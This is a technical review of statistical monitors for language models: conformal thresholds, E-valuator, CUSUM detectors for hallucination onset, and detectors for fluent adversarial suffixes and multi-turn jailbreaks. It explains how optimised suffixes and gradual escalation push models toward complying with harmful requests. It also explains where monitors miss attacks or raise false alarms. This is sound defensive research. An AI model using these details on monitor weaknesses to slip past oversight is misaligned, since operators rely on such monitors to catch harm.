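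*DreamGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that uses a similar cutoff, set using the highest risk score from each safe run, but its evaluation also labels the first hazardous step. The main timing measure is the share of unsafe runs in which the monitor intervenes before that step, so missed runs and late interventions both lower it. A second measure is how many steps before the hazard the monitor intervenes, again averaged only over the successes.

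### A guarantee on missed detections

Some operators would rather limit the share of unsafe outputs that get through. For this they can calibrate the same threshold on unsafe sequences. The monitor misses an unsafe sequence if its score never falls below the cutoff, so raising the cutoff reduces the number of misses. The operator takes the lowest cutoff for which

(m + 1) / (n₀ + 1) ≤ ε,

where n₀ is the number of unsafe calibration sequences and m is the number that the monitor would miss. With 99 unsafe sequences and a 10% target, it may miss at most 9.

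This does not limit the false-alarm rate. To limit both errors, the operator needs a cutoff high enough to catch enough unsafe sequences and low enough to let enough safe ones through, and with a weak verifier no such cutoff may exist. For Mistral's solutions, the threshold caught about 80% of wrong answers at a 20% false-alarm target. If its actual false-alarm rate was close to 20%, it could only just have met limits of 20% on both errors and could not have met limits of 10%.

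In experiments on MATH, Schirmer and colleagues found that missed detections stayed within the target. False alarms were common when the target was low, and more common for Claude than for Mistral. They link this difference to Claude's larger share of correct solutions. But the false-alarm rate is measured over correct solutions, so having more of them does not by itself raise it. Having few wrong solutions for calibration would make only a small difference, by making the rule slightly stricter. It seems more likely that Claude's mistakes look more like correct work, so the cutoff has to be higher to catch them.

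They left E-valuator out of this experiment because they think it can control only false alarms. They also write that they know of no existing monitor for language models with a guarantee on missed detections. Sadhuka and colleagues, who developed E-valuator, disagree that it can control only false alarms. In a footnote to the May 2026 version of their paper, they write that an operator can swap the two hypotheses and apply the same techniques.

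Swapping the hypotheses does limit missed detections, but the monitor then clears sound runs instead of flagging failing ones. The null hypothesis is that the run will fail, and rejecting it clears the run. The evidence against it is the density of the scores in successful runs divided by their density in failing ones. If this ratio is exact, the probability of ever clearing a failing run is at most α, by Ville's inequality. But a run that is never cleared can be flagged only when it ends, so this test cannot stop a run early on its own.

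A better option for early stopping is to keep the original ratio and use failing runs to set a cutoff low enough that nearly all of them reach it. Cutoffs can be calibrated this way for any statistic, so E-valuator can have the same guarantee as the threshold. Schirmer and colleagues are right that the published experiments with E-valuator limit only false alarms, but the method doesn't require that restriction. Neither team has tested how many false alarms E-valuator would raise with a limit on missed detections.

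### Replacing the verifier with a free signal

Running a verifier at every step takes computing time. The model that writes the answer already calculates a probability for each token, so Schirmer and colleagues tried using these probabilities as the safety signal. They scored each reasoning step by the lowest log probability among its tokens. For example, a step whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.02 scores ln 0.02, or about −3.9.

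They tested this signal on Mistral's solutions to MATH, with false-alarm targets from 5% to 50%. Near a target of 30%, the monitors caught more than 90% of wrong solutions using the verifier but only about 50% using token probabilities. A signal with no information would have caught 30%. Measures based on the full distribution over possible tokens did no better than the lowest token probability.

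A token can be improbable because the model made a mistake or because it used an unusual word or notation. That may explain the weak results, though the experiment doesn't test it. Replacing the verifier lowered the power of all four monitors by around 40 percentage points, while on the same solutions the choice between the conformal threshold and E-valuator made no visible difference at a 20% target. An operator with a weak signal would probably gain more from a better verifier than from a better rule.

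The signal that takes little compute could still serve as a first stage. Schirmer and colleagues suggest running additional safety checks after an alarm, which could remove many false alarms. But the second stage can't recover wrong solutions that the first misses, so with the cutoff that catches 50% of them, the two stages together catch at most 50%. To catch 90%, the first stage would need a much looser cutoff, and the compute-heavy checks would then run on a large share of correct solutions too.

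### Why the threshold lost in the earlier experiments

The PAC verifier in the E-valuator experiments is almost the same monitor as the high-probability threshold, yet it caught less than half as many failing runs as E-valuator on HotpotQA. It also had lower power than E-valuator on MATH, which is the closest comparison because both teams used that dataset.

| MATH experiments | Sadhuka and colleagues | Schirmer and colleagues |
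|---|---|---|
| Model solving the problems | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral-7B |
| Verifier | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
| Calibration of the threshold | High probability | Average and high probability |
| Power of the threshold | Lower than E-valuator's | About equal to E-valuator's |

The type of task can't explain the different results on MATH, since the problems came from the same collection. The models and verifiers differed, and the verifier is the most plausible cause. Math-Shepherd had an AUROC of 0.69 in the earlier experiments. At that AUROC, if the scores of good and bad solutions were normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold with 20% false alarms would catch about 45% of bad solutions. With the newer verifier, the threshold caught 75% to 80%. The comparison is rough, because the AUROC is an average over steps, while the share caught depends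 on the lowest score in a solution. But when one score can reveal most mistakes, accumulating several helps less.

The results on harmful text fit this explanation. E-valuator had no advantage on FineHarm, where the verifier was nearly perfect. It caught far more on the red-teaming conversations, where Llama Guard was much weaker. That weakness may come from how such classifiers are trained. *From Judgment to Interference*, the 2025 paper that introduced FineHarm's verifier, reports that moderators trained on complete outputs perform worse on unfinished ones. Schirmer and colleagues didn't test whether this was the problem with Llama Guard.

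The experiment with token probabilities fits this explanation less well. That signal was weak too, yet all four monitors had much lower power with it, and E-valuator did not recover the loss by combining the scores. A weak verifier therefore isn't enough to give a sequential test an advantage. The scores at different steps must also contain different information, so that five weak scores together are more informative than the worst of them. Neither team measured how much the scores in their data overlapped, so this part of the explanation is an inference.

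The verifier's round numbers probably widened the gap on HotpotQA, but they can't have been the main cause on MATH, because Math-Shepherd calculated its scores there from the network's output instead of writing them as text.

The calibration rules also favour the conformal threshold. With 99 safe sequences and a 20% target, the conformal threshold's false-alarm rate averages 20%. E-valuator's PAC cutoff, in its default settings, averages 10% with the same number of sequences and about 15.5% with 999. E-valuator also uses half of the labelled data to learn the likelihood ratio, which leaves fewer sequences for setting the cutoff. E-valuator could therefore have a real advantage that the equal power on MATH doesn't show. If the two groups' scores followed normal curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% at a false-alarm rate of 20% would catch only about 66% at 10%.

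How much this mattered depends on the size of the calibration set and on whether Schirmer and colleagues kept the default settings. Their high-probability threshold is the fairer comparison for the PAC version of E-valuator, since both limit the false-alarm rate with a stated confidence. Of these two, the threshold had negligibly higher power on FineHarm, and E-valuator had higher power on the red-teaming data.

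Long sequences could also put E-valuator at a disadvantage because its classifiers for late steps have few training examples. Sadhuka and colleagues train classifiers only up to the longest length at which the calibration data contain both successful and failing runs. After that point the ratio stays at its last value, however bad the new scores are. A constant cutoff continues to work at any length, and Schirmer and colleagues list its lighter demands on calibration data among its advantages. Neither team varied sequence length alone, so the size of this effect is unknown.

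Schirmer and colleagues thank Shuvom Sadhuka and Drew Prinster, two of E-valuator's developers, for an exchange about the method, but there seems to be no published reply or independent replication yet. Gao (October 2026) cites the threshold as earlier work on calibrated monitoring but doesn't repeat the comparison. A useful replication would run both statistics on the same scores at the same measured false-alarm rate. It would first replace Math-Shepherd with the newer verifier and keep the solutions unchanged. If E-valuator's lead on MATH then disappeared, the choice of verifier would explain that lead.

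## The first token of a hallucination: how much accumulation adds

Itkin, an independent researcher, used data with marked change points in the June 2026 preprint on hallucination onset. The experiments on whole answers and conversations lacked such data. The data come from *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 responses that language models wrote from source documents. Human annotators marked the words in each response that the source contradicts or doesn't support, and the first marked word is the change point.

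### Responses with a marked onset

Of the 2,700 responses in the test set, 943 contain a hallucination. The models that wrote the responses, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, date from 2023, so the delays may differ for newer models. The detectors receive 33 numbers, or features, for each token (here a whole word). *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) lists them all. Twenty describe the text, such as whether the word appears in the source. Seven come from a model that checks whether the source supports or contradicts the sentence, and six come from a small language model that measures how surprising the word is.

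The next token is hallucinated 0.44% of the time after a faithful token and 90.7% of the time after a hallucinated one. Hallucinated passages therefore last about 11 tokens on average (1/(1 − 0.907)). Itkin treats the first onset of hallucination as the only change in each response.

To compare the detectors fairly, Itkin joined the hallucination-free responses into one long stream and set each detector's threshold to give one false alarm per 100 tokens on average. The responses are about 120 tokens long, so this allows roughly one false alarm per response, though Itkin calls it a tight limit.

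### A CUSUM that learns its increments

CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios, so it requires an estimate of how probable each combination of values for the 33 features is among hallucinated tokens and among faithful ones. The simplest of Itkin's detectors assumes that every feature follows a normal distribution and is independent of the others. A feature such as "appears in the source" is not normally distributed, because it is either 0 or 1.

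As in E-valuator, a classifier can learn the ratio without any such assumption. Gong, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network-based CUSUM for online change-point detection*, show why. Suppose a network gives a token with features x the score φ, and training uses equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated tokens. With the usual logistic loss, the tokens with features x contribute

f₀ log(1 + e^φ) + f₁ log(1 + e^−φ),

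where f₀ and f₁ are the densities of x among faithful and hallucinated tokens. The slope of this expression is (f₀e^φ − f₁)/(1 + e^φ), which is zero when e^φ = f₁/f₀. The best possible score is therefore the log-likelihood ratio, which is exactly the increment that CUSUM needs. If hallucinated tokens are rarer in the training data, the score only shifts by a constant.

Itkin's main detector is a recurrent network, which keeps a set of numbers called its hidden state and updates them with each token. Its output is the log-odds that the current token is hallucinated, given everything so far. Itkin reads this output in two ways. One is to compare it directly with a threshold. The other is to feed it into a CUSUM,

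S = max(0, S + log-odds − k),

where k lies halfway between the network's average log-odds on faithful and on hallucinated tokens.

Thresholding the network's output at each token is already a kind of sequential test, because the hidden state carries evidence forward. Summing the log-odds across tokens counts some evidence more than once, because the log-odds at each token already reflect earlier tokens. Itkin argues that a network of this kind approaches the optimal detector as its errors approach zero, but the argument only covers a threshold on the output without the extra sum.

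*Automatic Change-Point Detection in Time Series via Deep Learning* (2022) has a related result for complete series. A simple neural network can reproduce the classical CUSUM test for a change in the mean, so with enough training data such a network should perform at least as well as CUSUM.

### Most of the speed comes from the score

The table gives the results at an average run length of 100 tokens. The linear threshold uses logistic regression, and the nonlinear one uses gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

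| Detector | Average delay, caught onsets only | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with assumed normal distributions | about 41 tokens | not reported |
| Linear score, threshold on each token | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear score, threshold on each token | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network, CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The CUSUM with the wrong distributions was slower than a plain threshold on a learned score. Accumulation can't make up for a bad score, because the sum is then mostly noise. Itkin found that adding features to this detector made it worse, since each one added another modelling error.

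Going from the linear threshold to the recurrent CUSUM saves 19.3 tokens, which Itkin divides into three steps. Replacing the linear score with the nonlinear one, still with a threshold on each token, saves 12.9 tokens, two-thirds of the total. Feeding the nonlinear score into a CUSUM saves another 4.5, about a quarter. Replacing that score with the recurrent network saves the last 1.9, which is within the margin of error. When Itkin retrained all the detectors with five random seeds, accumulation saved 3.4 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so the effect was fairly consistent across training runs.

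Accumulation probably contributes more than a quarter, because the "per-token" scores aren't purely per-token. By the count in Itkin's companion paper, 12 of the 33 features summarise other tokens, for example the share of new words among the last 5, 10 or 20. A threshold on a score built from them is partly a window rule, so the experiment measures what a CUSUM adds to detectors that already have some memory.

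Some features also depend on text that comes after the token being scored. The judgement about whether the source supports a sentence uses the whole sentence, and another feature gives the token's position as a fraction of the finished response's length. A live monitor can't compute either when the token appears. If the onset experiments used these features unchanged, as their description suggests, the reported delays are too short for all the detectors.

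### What the missed onsets do to the comparison

The fastest detector in the table caught the fewest onsets. According to Itkin's abstract, every detector caught less than a third, but the nonlinear threshold caught 40%.

The recurrent CUSUM's shorter delay may partly reflect the onsets it missed. The recurrent network's threshold caught 30% of onsets after 13.4 tokens on average, and its CUSUM caught 24% after 11.5. The same gap would appear if both caught the same 24% equally fast and the threshold alone caught another 6% after an average of 21 tokens. At a run length of 200, however, the CUSUM was slightly faster (13.3 tokens against 14.0) and caught more onsets (32% against 27%), so missed onsets don't fully explain its advantage.

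With misses and premature alarms counted at full length, Itkin reports average delays of 56 to 66 tokens but doesn't break this range down by detector. Another detector in the table caught only 2% of onsets and had an average delay of 80.6 tokens, so roughly 80 tokens must remain after a typical onset. If every miss counts as 80 tokens, the estimated average delay is shortest for the nonlinear threshold on each token, at about 55 tokens, followed by about 60 for the recurrent threshold, 64 for the recurrent CUSUM and 65 for the linear threshold.

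That ranking is uncertain. In another of Itkin's tests, the recurrent CUSUM caught 31% of onsets and averaged 56 tokens, about the same as the nonlinear threshold here. But accumulation no longer has a clear advantage once missed onsets are counted.

As a baseline, suppose a monitor ignores the text and raises an alarm at each token with probability 1%, and the onset comes at token 50 with 80 tokens to go. The monitor stays silent until the onset 61% of the time. When it does, it fires before the end 55% of the time. It therefore catches 33% of onsets by chance, about 35 tokens late, and its average delay is about 65 tokens when misses are counted. The comparison is rough because real responses vary in length, but the linear threshold is hard to distinguish from this monitor. The recurrent detectors clearly react to the onset, since their alarms come much sooner after it.

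Many of the failures are alarms that came too early. As the run length rises from 50 to 100 to 200, the threshold gets stricter, and the share of onsets that the recurrent CUSUM catches rises from 19% to 24% to 32%. A stricter threshold can't produce an alarm where a looser one produced none, so the extra catches must come from responses in which the looser threshold had already given a false alarm before the onset.

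CUSUM theory also assumes that a change lasts until the alarm, but many hallucinations end sooner. The companion paper counts 13,277 hallucinated passages in all of RAGTruth, with a median length of 5 tokens, while the recurrent CUSUM needs 11 or 12 tokens on average to raise an alarm. Some of the alarms that count as catches must therefore come after the first hallucination has ended. These alarms may be responses to a later hallucination, or false alarms that happen to follow an onset.

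### The information rate of a score

Lorden's lower bound on the detection delay at a run length of 100 is ln 100 divided by D, the divergence between the features of hallucinated and faithful tokens. Itkin estimates D at 3.5 nats per token, so the minimum delay is 4.6/3.5, or 1.3 tokens. The recurrent CUSUM's delay of 11.5 tokens is about nine times as long.

To explain the gap, Itkin calculates how much evidence the learned score supplies per token. Let Y be the amount that one token adds to the CUSUM before any reset. It has a negative average on faithful tokens and a positive one on hallucinated tokens. Let ω be the positive number for which e^(ωY) averages 1 over faithful tokens. For independent tokens and a high threshold h, the average run length is then roughly e^(ωh), and the delay is roughly h divided by the average of Y on hallucinated tokens. Together these give

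delay ≈ ln(average run length) / I, where I = ω × average of Y on hallucinated tokens.

The quantity e^(ωY) is the payoff of a fair bet against the hypothesis that the token is faithful. The score's information rate, I, is the average logarithm of that payoff on hallucinated tokens. If Y is the true log-likelihood ratio, ω is 1 and I equals D. No other score can have a higher rate, for the same reason that no bettor can do better than the correct guess in E-valuator's setting.

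For the recurrent network, ω is 0.95 and the average gain is 0.82, so I is 0.78 nats per token, less than a quarter of 3.5. The formula then predicts a delay of 4.6/0.78, or 5.9 tokens. Short hallucinations are hard to catch because a five-token hallucination supplies only 3.9 of the 4.6 nats required.

Recalibrating the network's probabilities hardly helps. Dividing every score by 2 halves the average gain but doubles ω, so I stays the same. A correction that could stretch some parts of the scale more than others raised I only from 0.78 to 0.87.

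The observed delay of 11.5 tokens is still about twice the predicted 5.9. Neighbouring scores are highly correlated, so each new score adds little information, and a formula that allows for this predicts a delay of about 126 tokens. Itkin rejects that figure as ten times too long and attributes the twofold gap to the short time in which detection happens.

However, the 11.5-token delay covers only caught onsets, while both formulas predict an average over all onsets. A typical onset has about 80 tokens left after it, so an average delay of 126 would mean that most onsets went uncaught, as they did. The correlation between tokens may therefore explain more of the poor performance than Itkin allows. When misses are included, the delay is 56 to 66 tokens, which makes the floor 40 to 50 times too low rather than nine times.

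### How far to trust the floor of 1.3 tokens

The estimate of 3.5 nats assumes that the features are independent and normally distributed, the same assumption that made the simplest CUSUM so slow. But the features overlap heavily. Three are averages of the same quantity over 5, 10 and 20 tokens, and the estimate adds their divergences as if each were new evidence. Itkin concedes that the value is only an order-of-magnitude estimate and checks it with a nearest-neighbour method, which gives 2.8 nats and a floor of 1.6 tokens. The 2.8 nats may also be too high. Tokens in the same hallucinated passage have very similar features, so if the sample contains whole passages, hallucinated tokens will seem closer together, and further from faithful ones, than they are across responses.

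If the scores of faithful and hallucinated tokens followed normal curves of equal width, a divergence of 3.5 nats would correspond to an AUROC of 0.97. In the companion paper, a recurrent network that reads forwards reached 0.80, which corresponds to about 0.7 nats, close to the 0.78 that Itkin measured. Even networks that also read the text after each token levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.845, whatever their design.

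Itkin attributes the missing evidence to compressing 33 features into one number. But the true log-likelihood ratio is also one number per token, and by Itkin's own theorem it loses none of the evidence. So either none of these networks learned anything close to the true ratio, or the features contain much less usable evidence than 3.5 nats. The second explanation seems more likely, because so many different designs stopped at the same level.

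Another of Itkin's experiments suggests the same thing. Itkin had the original model write each response five more times and added a feature measuring how much these versions contradicted each sentence of the original. The feature added 0.83 nats by the nearest-neighbour estimate, but detection didn't improve. Itkin concludes that the single score fails to use the new evidence, but the estimate overstating that evidence would also explain the result.

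The evidence is also spread unevenly within a hallucination. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) measured how uncertain four open-weight models were at each token of their own RAGTruth responses. This uncertainty detected the first token of a hallucination with an AUROC of almost 0.8, but the AUROC for later tokens was only slightly above 0.5. Once the model has written a false word, the words that follow from it are no longer surprising. With a signal like this, a CUSUM has almost nothing to add up after the first token, so a threshold on that token would do about as well. Snel and Oh tested only simple signals, and the combined features stay informative for more tokens. In the companion paper, the surprise signal jumps at the onset, while the signal for contradiction with the source rises gradually, which suits accumulation better.

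A CUSUM may also improve by tracking how widely token features vary, since Itkin found that hallucinated and faithful tokens differ more in this variation than in their feature averages. Such a CUSUM caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the nonlinear threshold at the same run length, with similar delays, though only for responses from open-weight models.

### A signal that misses confident repetition

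*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) is a small study of how to stop a model when its reasoning goes wrong. It shows how much depends on the signal. An obvious signal is the log probability of each token plus the entropy, which is the average surprise under the model's own probabilities. If the model samples from those probabilities, the signal averages zero at every token, whether the reasoning is right or wrong, so its running sum is a martingale. When a model confidently repeats itself, each token has a probability near 1, so both terms are close to zero and the sum hardly moves. On synthetic data, a monitor built on this signal raised an alarm in 63% of healthy streams and only 42% of confident loops.

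Ettifouri and colleagues used a score between 0 and 1 that combines uncertainty with a direct measure of repetition. Their monitor is a CUSUM built from bets that the score will exceed a baseline. They tested it on 100 school maths problems with a small DeepSeek model, in a standard version and a compressed 4-bit one. With a baseline of 0.15, below the healthy average of 0.23, the monitor raised an alarm on 93% to 95% of solutions. Raising the baseline to 0.41, which 90% of healthy tokens stay below, made the monitor far more selective, but its false-alarm rate was still about 20% instead of the intended 5%.

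The 5% limit fails for two reasons. The bets aren't always fair, because the repetition measure covers a sliding window, so one high score makes the next one likely to be high too. Even with fair bets, a CUSUM guarantees only an average run length before a false alarm. If the alarm level was 20, as a 5% limit implies, the guaranteed average would be just 20 tokens, while the solutions were about 1,000 tokens long.

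Loops were also rare. The compressed model's main fault was that it didn't stop. Of its wrong solutions, 49% hit the 2,048-token limit, compared with 6% of its correct ones. The calibrated monitor caught 46% of that model's failures. A fixed length limit would have flagged about as many with fewer false alarms, but only after the model had used all 2,048 tokens.

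## Attacks spread over many tokens or turns

Hallucinated passages are usually short, so a CUSUM has few scores to add up. Accumulation should help most when each score looks ordinary but a long run of them is shifted in the same direction. Suppose 100 tokens in a row have scores half a standard deviation above normal. A three-sigma threshold on single tokens would fire at least once in 46% of such passages and in 13% of normal ones. But if the scores are independent, their average is five standard errors above normal, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Attackers sometimes produce such runs by adding machine-optimised text to a prompt or by spreading a request over several turns.

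### Entropy as a signal of optimised text

An adversarial suffix is text appended to a request that the model would normally refuse. A program searches for wording that makes the model comply. Monitors can detect unnatural suffixes by their high perplexity (the exponential of the average surprise per token), but newer programs also keep the text fluent.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, use entropy instead. As a model reads a prompt, it gives every possible next token a probability p. The entropy at that point is

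H = −Σ p ln p.

Entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token, and ln 4, or 1.39, if four tokens are equally probable. It depends only on how uncertain the model was before the next token, whereas perplexity depends on which token actually comes next. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observed that optimised suffixes often raise the entropy and keep it high.

The baseline comes from the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions at the start of every conversation. The monitor calculates the median entropy of the prompt's tokens, then their median distance from that value, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it equals the standard deviation for normal data. A few very uncertain tokens would distort a mean and a standard deviation but hardly affect these two medians. If the median is 2.0 and the scaled distance is 1.2, a user token with an entropy of 3.2 has a standardised value Z of (3.2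 − 2.0) / 1.2 = 1.

The monitor subtracts a constant k (0 in the main experiments) from each value and adds the results in a CUSUM. When the sum reaches the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and treats the token after the last reset to zero as the start of the suspicious text. In an example on Alshaalan and Rodrigues's conference poster, the threshold is 43.9. The sum would take about 44 tokens to reach it from zero if a suffix raised Z by 1 on average, and about 88 if the suffix raised Z by 0.5.

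For independent, normally distributed data, a CUSUM designed to detect a shift of m standard deviations uses k = m/2, so the sum tends to fall on harmless text. Setting k = 0 removes this downward drift. Even if the values for harmless text were independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the sum would reach 43.9 after roughly 2,000 tokens on average. Long harmless prompts are therefore more likely to set off an alarm than short ones, and correlation between tokens would usually make the sum reach that level sooner.

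### Results on six models

The benchmark had 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five attack methods and 1,012 harmless prompts with similar perplexity. The competing rule, a windowed threshold, averages the surprise in blocks of 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 tokens and compares the highest average with a cutoff.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues report F1, the harmonic mean of power and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). A rule that flags every prompt in this balanced benchmark scores 0.67, so 0.67 is the baseline for judging the other scores. The table gives the best block length for each model.

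| Model | F1, windowed threshold | F1, entropy CUSUM | AUROC, windowed threshold | AUROC, entropy CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The CUSUM did clearly better on the two LLaMA models. On Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the best block length was a single token, and this simple threshold did about as well as the CUSUM. The CUSUM's F1 varied between test folds, with standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.11, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence.

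These comparisons change both the signal and the rule, since the windows use surprise and the CUSUM uses entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues separated the two on LLaMA-2-7B. With surprise as the signal, a CUSUM reached an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.73 for single tokens and 0.74 for the best block length. With entropy, the CUSUM reached 0.82 and the single-token threshold 0.70. These results are good evidence that accumulation itself helps on that model. Surprise was also the better signal there, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because it let them take the baseline from the system prompt.

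At the cutoff with the highest F1, 79.6% of the prompts that set off the CUSUM were attacks in which the alarm fell inside the suffix, and the other 20.4% were harmless prompts. For the windowed thresholds, between 17% and 46% of flagged prompts had alarms only inside the suffix. But the CUSUM could hardly have raised an alarm before the suffix, because the harmful requests that come first are usually short. For it to reach its cutoff of 43.9 within 15 tokens, the standardised entropy would have to average nearly 3. The percentages also don't measure how accurately the CUSUM's last reset marks the start of the suffix.

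### Why a cutoff with the best F1 can still be useless

Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose each cutoff to maximise F1 on the training data, which places no limit on false alarms. In a smaller test with 724 attacks and 790 harmless prompts, the CUSUM caught 84% of attacks and flagged 29% of harmless prompts. A windowed threshold caught 82% and flagged 37%.

They then replaced the harmless prompts with ones that had higher perplexity, as technical or multilingual text might. At the largest increase in perplexity, the CUSUM's false-alarm rate was 18%, but the windowed cutoff with the best F1 flagged 99% of harmless prompts. Flagging every prompt gives an F1 of about 0.65 when the two classes are nearly equal in size, so maximising F1 can select a cutoff that hardly distinguishes between them.

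F1 also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 prompts are attacks, and the CUSUM has the 84% power and 29% false-alarm rate of the smaller test. It would raise 84 true alarms and 2,871 false ones, for an F1 of about 0.05. An operator who needs a stated false-alarm rate would have to calibrate the cutoff on harmless prompts instead.

The advantage disappeared on unfamiliar attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues left out one of the five attack methods when setting the cutoff, then tested on that method. The CUSUM's average F1 was 0.47, compared with 0.48 for the best windowed threshold. Both values are low partly because each test had far fewer attacks than harmless prompts. The comparison slightly favours the windows because it uses the block length that did best on each test.

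Setting k to −0.5 raised the CUSUM's F1 on all six models, by as much as 0.08. But with a negative k, the sum climbs even on normal text, so the score partly measures the length of the prompt. Comparing it with a baseline that flags long prompts would show how much of the gain comes from entropy.

High false-alarm rates matter less if an alarm only triggers a better check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used the CUSUM to decide which of 17,297 mostly harmless prompts to send to Llama Guard. With the first version of Llama Guard, this avoided 42% of calls, compared with 18% for the best windowed threshold. The CUSUM lowered power from 85% to 82% and raised precision from 77% to 81%.

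### Adding up risk over a conversation

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a CUSUM to attacks in which a user moves towards a harmful request over several turns. Its monitor raises an alarm if it predicts that the model will eventually comply. The paper defines compliance as the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers label harmful. The detection lead is the number of turns by which the alarm precedes that reply.

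Before each reply, a network takes the internal state of the monitored model, Qwen2.5-7B, and produces a risk score r between 0 and 1. The monitor limits r to between 0.000001 and 0.999999, so that no single turn has infinite weight, and converts it into log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)). It then subtracts κ, the average log-odds in benign conversations, and adds the result to a CUSUM.

Suppose κ is −2.2, the log-odds of a risk score of 0.1. A turn with a score of 0.3 has log-odds of −0.85, so it adds 1.35 to the sum. Four such turns bring the sum to 5.4, but a fixed threshold of 0.5 on single scores would not flag any of them.

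If the sum is below the alarm threshold but above a set fraction of it, the conversation is in a "gray zone" and the monitor runs a further check. A small network called a world model predicts how the internal state would change over the next three turns. It simulates eight continuations with user turns drawn from past attacks and eight with user turns from benign conversations. If the average sum for the attack continuations is far enough above the average for the benign ones, the monitor raises the alarm early.

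### Detection rates and turns gained

Yan and colleagues compared SafeDream with five guardrails that judge each turn separately and three models retrained to refuse harmful requests. They counted a refusal by a retrained model as an alarm. The table shows some results on XGuard-Train, the largest of three data sets. Its attack conversations average about five turns.

| Monitor | Type | Power | False-alarm rate | Average lead in turns |
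|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Single-turn guardrail | 73% | 22% | −0.53 |
| GuardReasoner | Single-turn guardrail | 62% | 15% | −0.18 |
| SelfDefend | Single-turn guardrail | 64% | 22% | −0.07 |
| TARS | Retrained model | 85% | 6% | 0.38 |
| SafeDream | CUSUM with further check | 89% | 8% | 1.11 |

On the other two data sets, SafeDream had a power of 90% and 92%, false-alarm rates of 8% and 7%, and leads of 1.06 and 1.20 turns. The single-turn guardrails all had negative leads and higher false-alarm rates.

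This comparison doesn't show that accumulation beats a calibrated single-turn threshold, because Yan and colleagues trained SafeDream on conversations from the same data sets but used the guardrails as released, with their default cutoffs. They also had GPT-4o write the benign conversations, while a different multi-agent system had produced the XGuard attacks, so a trained monitor could have learned differences in style as well as in risk.

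Like power, the lead is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate. It is also undefined for missed attacks, which were 11% of the total on XGuard-Train. If compliance is defined as the first reply that any one of the three classifiers flags as harmful, SafeDream's lead falls from 1.11 turns to −1.53. So whether SafeDream warns before harm depends on how serious a reply has to be to count as harm.

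### What the CUSUM contributes

Removing parts of SafeDream gives a more direct test of accumulation.

| Version on XGuard-Train | Power | False-alarm rate | Average lead in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| Without simulated continuations | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the CUSUM is essential for suppressing false alarms. But the version without it also caught more attacks, and sooner, as a monitor with a looser cutoff would. If the scores of attack and benign conversations were normally distributed with equal spread, tightening that version's cutoff to give a false-alarm rate of 7.9% would leave it with a power of about 89%, the same as the full system. By this rough calculation, the CUSUM only reduced false alarms by letting more attacks through. A fair test would calibrate both versions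 to the same false-alarm rate and then compare power and lead.

The simulated continuations seem to contribute more, since removing them both lowered power and raised false alarms. Removing only the further check in the gray zone could not have raised false alarms, because that check can only add alarms. The simulations also provide training examples for the network that produces the risk scores, so the scores probably got worse without them.

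### Whether the optimality theorem applies

Yan and colleagues justify their choice of CUSUM by calling it "provably optimal" and citing Moustakides. His theorem covers sums of exact log-likelihood ratios from independent observations, but SafeDream's increments are not exact log-likelihood ratios and are not independent.

Even a perfect classifier would not give the right increments here. Its log-odds equal the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant that reflects how common the two classes are. Over benign turns, the log-likelihood ratio averages −D(P₀‖P₁), where P₀ and P₁ are the distributions for benign and risky turns. Subtracting the average benign log-odds therefore leaves

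log-likelihood ratio + D(P₀‖P₁),

so every increment is too large by the same amount. As with k = 0 in the entropy monitor, the sum then has no tendency to fall while a conversation is benign. Itkin's recurrent detector avoids this by subtracting more than the average for normal data.

SafeDream scores each turn from an internal state that reflects the whole conversation so far, so the CUSUM counts some evidence more than once. The network's training labels also mark whether the reply at a given turn is harmful, not whether the user is carrying out an attack.

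The theorem's criterion, worst-case delay at a given average run length, is also a poor match, because operators of a chatbot whose conversations last five turns need a low false-alarm rate per conversation. The sum may still be a good statistic, but only experiments can show how good it is. Alshaalan and Rodrigues don't claim that their own monitor is optimal. They call it a heuristic because entropy isn't a likelihood ratio and neighbouring tokens depend strongly on one another.

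### Smoothed scores in production

Anthropic's classifiers for requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons use a rule between a single-score threshold and a CUSUM. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations and scores every token. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations.

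During training, they average the scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one misleading word can't condemn a whole answer. In use, the monitor keeps an exponential moving average,

S = γ × new score + (1 − γ) × S,

and compares it with a cutoff. It needs to store only one number. With γ = 0.1, an old score loses half its weight after about seven tokens, and independent noise averages out about as well as over a 19-token window.

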